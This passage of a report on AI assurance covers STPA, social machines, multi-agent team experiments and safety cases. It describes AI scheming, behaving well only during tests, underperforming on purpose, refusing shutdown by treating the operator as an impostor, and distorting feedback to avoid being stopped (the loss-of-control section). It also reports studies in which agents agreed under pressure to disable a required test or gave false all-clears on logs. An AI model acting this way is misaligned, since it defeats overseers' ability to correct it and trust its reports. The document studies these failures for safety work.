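| Domain | Source of risk | Example from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts depend on one another | Misclassification prevented path prediction, which prevented early braking |
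| Organisational | Supervision, staffing and governance | Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one and had no safety management system |
| Technological | What the equipment can and can't do | Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have prevented a fatal collision |
| Epistemic | What people know and fail to learn | Operators regularly met jaywalkers, but the software did not assume that a pedestrian in the road might be crossing it |
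| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Managers prized miles driven and believed that one person could stay vigilant for hours |

An analyst could find most of these with STPA. Macrae also describes how they reinforced one another. Uber reportedly put one operator in each car instead of two because it wanted more miles, and introduced the one-second delay because it wanted a smoother ride. The delay made the car more dependent on an alert operator, while the staffing cut made it less likely that the car would have one.

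Macrae calls the framework provisional. It comes from a single accident, and some of the evidence about Uber's motives comes from press interviews with staff. He read the reports with existing accident theories in mind, so the resemblance between the five domains and those theories is unsurprising and only weak confirmation. The domains are more useful for reminding an analyst who has been thinking only about equipment to consider the rest of the system.

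### When the controlled process is an AI

The head-CT tool can mislead a radiologist, but it has no aims of its own. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to people supervising an AI system that might have aims of its own. The paper lists ways the AI could cause each part of the control loop to fail.

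Several of the scenarios concern the supervisors' process model. The supervisors may believe that testing has confirmed the AI's goals when the AI recognised the tests and behaved well only while they lasted. They may also underestimate the AI's abilities because it held back. Other scenarios concern the supervisors' commands. If the AI acts much faster than its supervisors, a correct command can arrive too late. The AI might also refuse a shutdown order by treating the person who gives it as an impostor.

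The supervisors may also know that they should switch the system off but be unwilling to, because revenue, an essential service or their own reputations depend on it. Or they may relax the rules after a period without incidents because they mistake luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary. Both are examples of the ordinary drift that Rasmussen described.

Deception is a newer problem for STPA. Faults in an aircraft sensor don't depend on what the aircraft is about to do, so a second sensor usually helps. A deceptive AI would distort feedback when accurate feedback would lead someone to stop it, and it might distort every channel it could reach. The analyst then has to look for feedback that the AI can't influence, which more copies of the same monitor won't provide.

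Barrett and colleagues defend the approach partly by analogy with a chief executive, who controls an organisation that knows far more than any one person and whose members can also deceive. They concede that an AI's speed and the scale of its deception may make the problem different in kind. Their analysis covers a single control loop, in which people control an AI while the system is in use. It leaves out managers and regulators, teams of AI agents, and supervisors who rely on AI themselves. Their worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI watches online chats for bomb threats, so they have shown that the method generates relevant scenarios, but not that it prevents losses or does better than other methods. They think the method would be useful even if some future AI proves uncontrollable, because failing to draw a working control structure would be a reason not to build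 the system.

### The edge of the analysis

Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and advise analysts to include whatever the designers have some control over. Different analysts following this advice will define different systems. The manufacturer of the head-CT tool would leave out the hospital's night roster, and the hospital would leave out the manufacturer's updates. Suppose an update loosens the threshold and causes more false alarms in the same month that the hospital removes a night radiologist. Both organisations could analyse their own systems carefully and still miss this combined hazard.

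Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticizes the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for defining a system too narrowly. The report's definition includes models, interfaces and content filters but not the people who use them. Dobbe argues that nobody can call a model safe in isolation, and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because a general-purpose model has no particular context of use.

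The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because some constraints hold in nearly every context. A developer can decide that no member of the public should get instructions for making a nerve agent, and can build that into the model before knowing who will use it. This requirement still comes from a loss in the wider world, as Dobbe says it should. But the developer can do this part of the safety work in advance, and the people who deploy the model have to do the rest.

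The boundary also determines whose losses count. If officials worried about fraud had listed the losses for the Dutch benefits system, they might have included public money and left out families' debts. Dobbe acknowledges in his earlier work that system safety methods "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and he wants vulnerable people to take part in defining the system. Wider participation would help, as would joint analyses by manufacturers and hospitals. Every analysis still needs a boundary, but outsiders can challenge it if it is written down.

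Even inside the boundary, nobody can show that an analysis has found every hazard. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. In some cases there had been an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. Those blind trials are the best answer to the suspicion that "inadequate control" is a label anyone can attach to an accident afterwards. However, the evidence their handbook cites for these claims is a set of presentations at workshops devoted to STAMP and STPA, and finding more than other methods doesn't show that STPA finds all the hazards. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis that can guarantee completeness.

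Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, tries to narrow the gap by giving loss scenarios a formal structure, so that reviewers can check them for completeness. The hospital's control structure contains 14 control actions. Combining these with the four kinds of unsafe action gives 56 cases to check, before anyone considers the circumstances of each. A reviewer can easily see that an analyst has skipped a case, but would find it much harder to notice a missing controller. For example, the structure omits the technicians who connected the new scanner in LS-2, although they could have told the radiologists that the tool would reject scans from it.

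The hospital also can't tell from a long list of scenarios which ones are likely, and Leveson objects to assigning them probabilities. The team can rank the scenarios by how bad the loss would be, but in the head-CT example nearly all of them lead to the same loss.

Kroll and colleagues warn that once an analysis is finished, safety practices become hazards themselves if people believe they have "solved" safety. Writing documents can become a ritual, and a thick file may hide a risk better than no file. An official critic doesn't help much if colleagues see the criticism as a formality. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold but had no power to stop the launch.

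Advocates of system safety reply that the analysis should continue as long as the system runs. Dobbe recommends audits that check whether the design assumptions still hold, investigations that look beyond the last person to touch the controls, and reporting systems that staff can use without fear of punishment. All of these supply feedback that management can ignore, as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

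Kroll and colleagues find a partial remedy in site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Its teams agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will tolerate. When a service exceeds it, they delay new features, and a leader can overrule them only by doing so openly and accepting some consequences. The comparison has limits, because these teams accept a planned amount of failure, and companies have their own reasons to avoid downtime. Where safety only costs a company money, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for instance from a regulator. The hospital could still commit itself in the same way. Before it cuts the night shift, it could agree to bring back the second radiologist after a set number of waits over the ceiling, without debating the budget again.

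## People and computers as one social machine

An analyst using STPA has to name the controllers. This is fairly easy in the hospital, because the head of department sets the roster and the radiologists work to it. It is much harder for Wikipedia, where volunteers choose their own tasks and correct one another's work. Researchers who study such systems start from the people and computers together, which they call a social machine. They hold that its behaviour comes from the interaction between the two, so someone has to observe it as a whole.

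### From a division of labour to a joint process

The modern sense of the term "social machine" comes from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. In *Weaving the Web*, written with Mark Fischetti in 1999, he imagined using computers to set up processes where people "do the creative work and the machine does the administration". On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers write the articles, while the software stores them and shows everyone the current version.

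Smart and Shadbolt, in *Social Machines*, find the division too strict. People rarely create anything without tools, and the tools shape the result. There is also no reason for people and computers to keep to these two roles. They define social machines as Web-based socio-technical systems in which people and technology are both "participant machinery", the working parts of a process that belongs to the whole system. Their example is Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify galaxies from telescope images. The website's software can't classify the galaxies alone, and the volunteers need it to share out the images and combine their answers.

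reCAPTCHA turns the original division round. Websites use it to keep out automated accounts by asking visitors to decipher an unclear image of text, and Google combines the answers to work out what the text says. As Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues (2019), in *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines*, point out, the people here do the administration and the machine does the creative work.

Their book reports on SOCIAM, a British research project that ran from 2012 to 2018. The researchers treat "machine" as a metaphor and chose not to fix a definition of "social machine". They list ten features that a social machine may share with an ordinary one, such as having parts, a design and a purpose. Most social machines have most of these features, but no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

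One way to classify social machines is by how much their participants deal with one another. Most people who solve a reCAPTCHA don't know they are taking part in anything. Volunteers at Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo, know they belong to a project, but they can classify galaxies without talking to each other. Wikipedia's editors have to engage with one another, because each changes what others have written. A social machine can also move between these classes. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people to do small online tasks, gave its workers no way to communicate, but they began to do so on unofficial forums, and a separate tool called Turkopticon lets them rate employers.

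A loose concept of a social machine makes assurance harder, since an auditor has to know what to audit, but it can include the hospital. Smart and Shadbolt's definition would exclude the hospital because it isn't based on the Web. Shadbolt and colleagues, however, are willing to count the *Oxford English Dictionary*, whose compilers began collecting examples of word use from volunteers in 1857. On this broader view, the radiologists, the head-CT tool and the rules for using it form one social machine that turns a queue of scans into reports.

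### Social machines with goals of their own

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, argue that some social machines are autonomous agents whose goals can differ from those of their users and designers. In their terms, an agent is anything that can choose among actions that affect its environment. It is autonomous if its internal state and its interactions with the environment determine the choice. It is goal-driven if, on average, its choices are better than random ones at bringing about some outcome. By these definitions, an ant colony is an autonomous, goal-driven agent.

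A simple example of a social machine is the ESP game, which pairs two strangers online at random and shows both the same image. Each player tries to guess which label the other will choose. They can't communicate, so the best strategy is to pick the most obvious word. The players only want to score points, but together they produce an increasingly accurate set of labels for a large collection of images.

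Mechanical Turk is usually not autonomous in this sense, because a customer outside the system specifies each task. YouTube's video recommender, by contrast, is autonomous. Its owner may set a general aim, such as more advertising revenue, but nobody at the company decides which video a particular user sees next. The system chooses each video based on what millions of people have watched and clicked on.

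Cristianini and colleagues adopt a slogan of the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does". If they are right, a regulator can't rely on a company's account of what its platform is for. The regulator would look at the outcomes the platform produces, and would keep checking them because the platform's goals may drift as new people join. They think this could help with legal regulation, but leave the question of responsibility open. They ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to keep fake news off a system that it can't steer, and whether it is reasonable to let such a system operate. No general method exists for setting incentives so that millions of separate choices add up to a desired result, though mechanism design, a branch of game theory, solves the problem for auctions and a few similar cases.

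Participants have even less control than designers. Shadbolt and colleagues describe a system Facebook set up in 2009 that let users vote on disputed changes to its privacy policy. The result would bind the company only if 30% of users took part, and turnout never reached 0.5%. In 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. Of the 668,000 people who voted on this proposal, 88% wanted to keep them, but Facebook abolished them.

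But the episode also shows how much Facebook controlled. It wrote the rules of the vote, ignored the result and shut the voting system down. The company still chooses what the social machine optimises and what users can do on it, and can switch it off, though plausibly nobody controls its detailed behaviour, such as which rumour spreads on a given day. Leveson would call the company a controller, perhaps one with poor feedback, and a regulator can hold a controller to a safety constraint.

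The definition of a goal is also very broad. Anything with regular effects brings them about more often than chance would, so those effects all count as goals. In the simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues, reordering the queue made patients with subarachnoid bleeding regularly wait longer, but it would be odd to call that the queue's goal. Someone still has to decide which outcomes matter, and a list of losses is more useful for that than a theory of agents.

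Other researchers use related concepts. "Human-machine network" is a looser term for linked people and devices, and Shadbolt and colleagues treat such networks as the building blocks of social machines. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) agree that people and machines form a single social system, but they object to treating the machines as one medium. They study many separate machines, such as trading algorithms and Wikipedia's bots, that respond to people and to each other. They exclude recommender systems, a central example for Cristianini and colleagues, as background infrastructure. An assessor using either concept would ask what a platform does to its users, but one who started from the social system would also ask what happens when two bots interact. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that bots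 on Wikipedia have carried on long-running conflicts with each other.

### What to observe

In *Observing Social Machines Part 1* (2013), De Roure, Hooper and colleagues asked what an observer of social machines should look at. One of their examples was a spam attack on a social website they helped to run. The attackers used services that paid people to create accounts. A tool like reCAPTCHA, which checks that a visitor is human, is little use against this, even when it works as specified. The administrators wrote scripts to help delete the spam, then connected the site to a shared blacklist of spammers' addresses. De Roure and colleagues treat the website, reCAPTCHA, the spam services, the clean-up team and the blacklist as separate social machines that affect one another.

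They suggest drawing each machine's boundary according to its purpose. Twitter, for example, may be many social machines on one infrastructure, including a short-lived one that forms around the hashtag #UKsnow. Leveson and Thomas instead draw it around what the designers control, which put the manufacturer's updates and the hospital's roster in separate analyses. If the purpose is to get every urgent scan read in time, the updates, the roster and the technicians who connect new scanners all fall inside the boundary.

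People may still disagree about a social machine's purpose. De Roure and colleagues acknowledge that one machine can have several purposes, as reCAPTCHA does, and that purposes change. If the hospital's managers bought the tool to save on staff, for example, the technicians would look irrelevant.

Because a social machine's parts and purpose change, De Roure and colleagues want observers to follow it from design to end. That might take only 12 hours for a spam bot, whereas Wikipedia had already lasted 12 years when they wrote. The hospital would have to measure waiting times before the tool arrived, soon after, and again once staff were used to it. The last measurement is the easiest to skip, but by then radiologists may have started to hurry through unflagged scans.

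Social machines can also combine by accident. In December 2012 the researchers connected Christmas tree lights to Twitter so that people could control them by tweet. The next day the tree had a new follower, probably another bot, whose profile linked to a dating site. The encounter was harmless, but nobody had planned it. In a second paper two years later, *Observing Social Machines Part 2*, De Roure, Hooper and colleagues warned that makers of internet-connected devices risked giving little thought to such accidental combinations or to deliberate misuse.

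That paper is mainly about methods. Logs show who did something but not why, so De Roure and colleagues recommend talking to the participants as well. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers classify images and discuss them on a forum, so an observer who only counted classifications would miss part of how the project makes discoveries. Similarly, the hospital's timestamps could show that radiologists leave unflagged scans until last, but someone would have to ask the radiologists whether they believe an unflagged scan has no bleed.

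### Measuring the "health" of a social machine

Some researchers hoped to monitor social machines much as doctors monitor patients. *A Streaming Real-Time Web Observatory Architecture* (Tinati, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes a system at the University of Southampton that collects live data from Web platforms so that observers can react to sudden changes. The team was examining six kinds of measure.

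| Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Overall activity | Messages or completed tasks per second |
| Community engagement | Whether the network of contacts has split into isolated groups |
| Individual users | How quickly newcomers learn to do the tasks |
| Topics | Which subjects are suddenly attracting activity |
| Content and sentiment | What people are discussing, and in what mood |
| Information flow | How far a phrase, image or link has spread |

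Tinati and colleagues give no level at which a social machine would count as unhealthy. De Roure and colleagues rely less on numbers and judge health by the stories a social machine enables people to tell. They treat its potential for storytelling as a sign of sociality, its responsiveness as a sign of sustainability, and collaboration between the storytellers as a sign of emergence. Two observers using this method could easily reach different verdicts. Their paper also mentions a quantitative study of ten Zooniverse projects, which used more than 50 million activity records from over 250,000 users to compare how much people took part in forums with how many tasks they did.

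These are mostly measures of how active a social machine is, and an active one can do a lot of damage. Activity scores would be high for a spam service with thousands of busy workers, and probably also for the online crowd that tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013, an effort that Shadbolt and colleagues say "bordered on farce". Using such scores as evidence of safety would raise a problem of construct validity, because they measure something else.

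The literature on social machines offers concepts and ways of observing systems, but not a safety method. Its researchers don't derive constraints from losses or set pass marks, and they haven't shown that their way of observing a system prevents accidents. A safety team could use their work to choose which parts of a system to examine, but would still need something like STPA to establish what must not happen.

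### Do groups have to be observed as groups?

The claim that collective behaviour has to be observed in the group itself is easier to test with AI agents than with people, because researchers can run the same model alone and in a team as often as they like. Several studies from late 2026 did this or something close to it, but none of the groups they tested included a real person.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents on the same programming jobs. In the team, a project manager divided each job among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep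 the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500.

Any program that stayed within the cost limit could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to choose how much safety to trade for savings, and teams traded away more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

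On another job, the agents built a news recommender from data in which the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer who had tested only single agents would not have known how the teams would behave, and testing the teams on sepsis would not have helped much in predicting how they would behave on the recommender.

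Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term since the 1960s for the way members of a group each leave a problem to the others. An agent assigned to code one module may never run the whole program, or may see the program miss patients and treat that as another agent's job. The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

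That analysis has some weaknesses. The language model had to quote evidence for every judgement, but it knew how each run had turned out before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its findings. On the recommender, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

The experiments with remedies are better evidence, because the researchers changed how the team worked and measured the result. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did giving them a group chat. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the job. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back into the range of single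 agents, and on the recommender task it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

The specification alone hardly affected how often agents tested the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own module, so the two remedies probably work in different ways.

These agents shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each act for a different simulated user and compete for something scarce. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator acting for all the users, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could communicate.

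| What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | An extra agent to lead the others |
| A queue for releasing software changes | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority (up to 97%) |
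| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | Firm instructions to book a visit the same day (95.3%) |
| A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With group orders, the problem was timing. In 94–99% of the completed team runs, someone sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but the request reached that agent's working context before checkout in only 47–67%.

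The remedies were specific to each setting. When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 45.5% came out right with no remedy applied. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference (47.4%), but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. More communication wasn't always better. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could only share patient notes succeeded in 81.0% of cases, while teams that could also send messages succeeded in 69.5%.

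The coordinator has an advantage because it sees every request at once, so some of the gap comes from splitting up information. In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol were 36 points behind their coordinator, compared with 4 points when each patient gave all the facts in one call. For Opus 5, the gap hardly changed, from 14 points to 12. Its agents often had the facts but still booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Once the clinic teams had firmer instructions, they beat the coordinator, so separate agents don't necessarily do worse.

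If tests of single agents are a poor guide to teams, evaluators could test each model among teammates. Wu, Pappu and colleagues did this in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), testing 19 models on 240 tasks that cover eight aspects of teamwork, from sharing information to resisting unsafe pressure. In most tasks, a scripted teammate causes a problem, for instance by pushing for a dangerous shortcut, while other AI models make up the rest of the team. A model's score includes only the tasks it can solve alone. Even so, every model scored lower than it did when its teammates behaved well, by 20.2 to 46.6 points. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points.

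The leading models passed at least 93% of the safety tests, which checked whether they resisted unsafe pressure and reported misconduct. Wu and colleagues then tested larger teams. In one software task, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to disable a required test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when four or more supported the request. With fifteen neutral teammates it agreed in 8%, so pressure raised the rate, not team size. Three other leading models never agreed to disable the test.

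In another task, the model had to check its teammates' test logs, and one teammate had deleted entries to hide a forbidden edit. With up to four teammates, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear. With sixteen, in 74% of runs, they opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still gave an all-clear for every log. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time. Further tests linked these failures to how much work the model had to review, so an evaluator might have found the problem by giving one agent a longer list of logs, without assembling a team.

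*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a clearer example of a group result that an evaluator could calculate from individual behaviour. Nine agents each had one job. They could send it to A, which had room for six jobs, send it to B, which had room for two, or wait. In one condition, the agents saw the same record of an earlier success. All nine chose A in each of the 24 runs, so they completed six jobs per run when they could have completed eight. The researchers used eleven batches of runs to measure how likely agents were to make each choice. They then predicted the results of another batch by assuming that the agents chose independently, and this prediction accounted for the average loss.

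A group's behaviour can sometimes be worked out from that of its members. Nine nearly identical agents with the same information tend to do the same thing, so an evaluator can estimate by simple multiplication how many will crowd into A. But the evaluator has to know what information the agents will share and how much room there is at A and B, which are facts about the system. In the sepsis study, the evaluator would also have had to know that a coder with one module behaves differently from an agent with the whole job. It is hard to think of every such condition in advance, so running the group is often the simplest way to find out which ones matter.

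Adding people makes prediction even harder. Wu and colleagues used people only to check a sample of 40 labels, and the other studies had no human group members either, so the evidence on mixed groups comes from other experiments. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that in a cooperative game about forming groups, people playing with bots that had learned from human behaviour did worse than groups of only people or only bots. Testing the people and the bots separately would not have revealed this. They also describe a more encouraging result, in which slightly random bots at central points of a network helped people coordinate faster and reduced conflicts even between people who weren't dealing with a bot directly. People's beliefs about their partners also matter. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting a partner to cooperate, but lost this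 advantage when the partner learned they were bots.

A safety lead may therefore not have the same effect in a hospital as it had in a team of coding agents. The hospital could try the role by making one radiologist on each shift responsible for the longest wait, with authority to reorder the queue. It would need to check whether waits got shorter and whether the other radiologists stopped watching the queue once a colleague was responsible for it.

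## Safety as an argument about one deployment

Results from one group may not carry over to another. A safety case avoids this problem because it is a written argument that one system is safe enough in one use, which others can check for flaws. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who work on critical systems such as flight control, defend this focus on a particular use. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that as systems contain more machine learning, assurance tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the wrong direction.

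The method is much older than modern AI. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted it in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In these industries the regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how it meets them, because detailed rules go out of date when technology changes quickly.

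### Building the case

A safety case starts with a top claim, which names the system, the setting and the property. The team breaks this claim into sub-claims, for instance one for each hazard found with STPA, and records the reasoning behind the division as a strategy. They keep dividing until evidence can support each sub-claim directly. They also record the context, which defines the terms, and the assumptions, which they accept without proof. Many teams draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with claims in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles.

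A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It may rebut a claim by suggesting that the claim is false, or undercut the evidence by suggesting that it doesn't bear on the claim.

A short case for the head-CT system might look like this, with invented details:

- CX-1 (context): The hospital uses version 3 of the tool on adult head scans from its three scanner models, with at least two radiologists on every shift.
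- G-1 (top claim): In this setting, ordering head scans with the tool is acceptably safe. The department reads every scan within an hour and misses no more bleeds than it did before.
- ST-1 (strategy): Argue over each hazard (H-1, a time-critical scan left unread, and H-2, doctors acting as though there were no such condition), then over later changes.
- G-2: The department reads every head scan within an hour. [H-1]
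- EV-1 (evidence for G-2): Timestamps from a three-month trial, with nights and unflagged scans counted separately.
- EV-2 (evidence for G-2): Tests of a timer that moves any scan to the front after 40 minutes.
- G-3: The radiologist will catch missed bleeds. [H-2]
- EV-3 (evidence for G-3): None yet.
- G-4: The hospital will notice within a month if G-2 or G-3 stops being true, and will act.
- EV-4 (evidence for G-4): Monthly figures, and a named manager who may switch the tool off.
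- AS-1 (assumption): The manufacturer will not change the model without telling the hospital.
- DF-1 (defeater for EV-1): Staff knew that the trial was timing them and may have worked faster than usual.

The second half of G-1 compares the department with its own past performance. Lee and colleagues point out that such arguments rely on a baseline that nobody has certified. If the department used to miss too many bleeds, G-1 allows that to continue. G-1 also doesn't require any benefit, so a tool that never flagged anything could satisfy it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, closes that gap with a standard top claim that also requires the system to "achieve its intended outcomes".

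In *Assurance 2.0*, a manifesto for stricter safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. G-1 fails this test because G-3 covers only the bleeds that the tool misses, and a radiologist could also dismiss a flagged bleed as another false alarm. This is a real possibility, since 59 of 153 flags are false with the average tool from the earlier example. The hospital needs a fifth claim about flagged scans, with its own evidence.

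### The claim about the radiologist

G-3 is about the bleeds the tool has missed, so the hospital needs more to support it than the radiologists' qualifications or their accuracy on all bleeds before the tool arrived. A bleed too faint for the tool to detect may also be hard for a person to see, so a radiologist who misses 5% of all bleeds could miss a much larger share of the ones the tool misses.

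The hospital first has to say how many of the tool's missed bleeds radiologists must catch. Suppose it claims that they catch at least 90%. It then needs records showing that someone opens every unflagged scan, reading times showing that nobody has started to hurry through these scans, and a direct measurement of how many of the missed bleeds radiologists find.

That measurement is slow to get from ordinary work. The average tool misses about six bleeds in 1,000 scans, so collecting 60 missed bleeds would take about 10,000 scans. A second specialist would have to find them by re-reading the unflagged scans, only one in 141 of which shows a bleed. The hospital could get the measurement faster by mixing in old scans with bleeds the tool is known to miss. If radiologists caught 57 of 60, the rate would be 95%, but with a statistical margin of about 86% to 98%, so the hospital could not yet be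 confident that the true rate was at least 90%. Experiments on other people overseeing AI may suggest what to expect, but they can't establish the rate for this department.

If the figure is poor, the hospital can have two people read each unflagged scan, or stop using the tool. It is better to find this out while the safety case is still a draft than after the staff roster depends on the tool.

### York's BIG argument

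The short case above takes for granted what "acceptably safe" means and who decides. Habli and colleagues at the University of York put those questions at the top of their template, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which has four layers.

The top layer is ethical and uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The argument about justice has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected, and that no group bears only risk. In the simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues, patients with subarachnoid bleeding waited longer so that others could wait less. A team using this layer would have to justify that to those patients or their representatives, or change the system. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning such principles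 into requirements. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home and also controls the curtains and heating. A support team can monitor the robot in case something goes wrong, so the designers have to weigh the user's privacy against their safety.

The next level down is the argument about the whole system, which has to cover operation both within and outside the intended conditions. For this argument, the team studies how people really work. In intensive care, for example, the written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency they may start on the doctor's word and get the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

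The third layer covers a model built for one purpose, and uses AMLAS. The York researchers examined a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can be dangerous. The model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a training penalty proportional to the amount by which a change in either direction exceeded 0.75. After retraining, the figure fell to 8%, which is a clear improvement on one hazard but still more than twice the clinicians' rate. Assessing the model alone can't establish whether 8% is acceptable.

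The bottom layer deals with general-purpose models, which a developer builds without knowing where people will use them. For each worrying capability, the developer argues either that it cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues want high confidence that such a model won't, for example, hide its behaviour during tests, but they prefer not to label it safe or unsafe until someone has chosen a use. This largely answers Dobbe's objection that a model with no particular context can't be safe.

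The template lets a reviewer trace a number in the training code up to the harm a patient might suffer. But its examples come from different systems, and none covers all four layers.

The system layer depends on knowledge of everyday work, which developers often lack. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects in York's own programme, ranging from ambulances to fruit-picking robots. Only one, with the Welsh Ambulance Service, had used a method for understanding the wider work system. Its researchers interviewed and observed staff, and sorted their findings under six headings: people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and the outside world. A few other projects used STPA. One team called its framework "human-centred", although the framework concentrated on predicting how drivers would take over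 from an automated car.

Preston and colleagues judged afterwards where a broader approach would have helped, so they haven't shown that it would have made any of the systems safer. They plan to develop a human-centred assurance framework to work alongside AMLAS. In the hospital, a human-centred study could reveal that the reading-room phone rings every few minutes at night, which matters to G-3 but wouldn't appear in an accuracy report.

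### Resting confidence on simpler parts

Critical systems engineers normally trust a part because they understand its behaviour almost completely. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone can't compensate for this. They would trust the AI as little as possible and base their confidence on simpler parts that guard it. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthy" perspective, which tries to assure the AI itself.

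The 40-minute timer in EV-2 is a guard of this kind. With the timer in place, G-2 depends mainly on having enough radiologists and hardly at all on a neural network.

A guard for G-3 is much harder to build, because it would have to recognise a bleed. Habli and colleagues describe a monitor that stops an AI component from sending sudden large changes to a drone's propellers. A simple program can measure the size of a change, but it cannot check whether an image classifier has just made a mistake, because it has no correct answer to compare against. Self-driving cars present the same problem, because a guard against collisions must be able to perceive other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that engineers need both perspectives. Where the guard itself needs AI, they look for ways to rely less on any one component, such as using several different ones.

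Suppose the hospital bought a second tool from another company. If each tool missed 6% of bleeds and their errors were independent, both would miss about one bleed in 280. But their errors may not be independent, because the two companies may have trained on similar scans and faint bleeds are hard for any tool. A safety case that multiplies the two miss rates needs evidence of independence, which means running both tools on the same bleeds and counting how often both miss. The radiologist differs more from the first tool than a second tool would, but she is not a simple or fully understood part of the system, and the tool she is checking may change how she behaves. From the dependability perspective, the safety case should therefore not rely mainly on G-3.

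### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In April 2026 a group of outsiders tried to take a published safety case apart. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined an argument that Google DeepMind researchers had made about Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used inside the company. The argument concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. It had two main premises:

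- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
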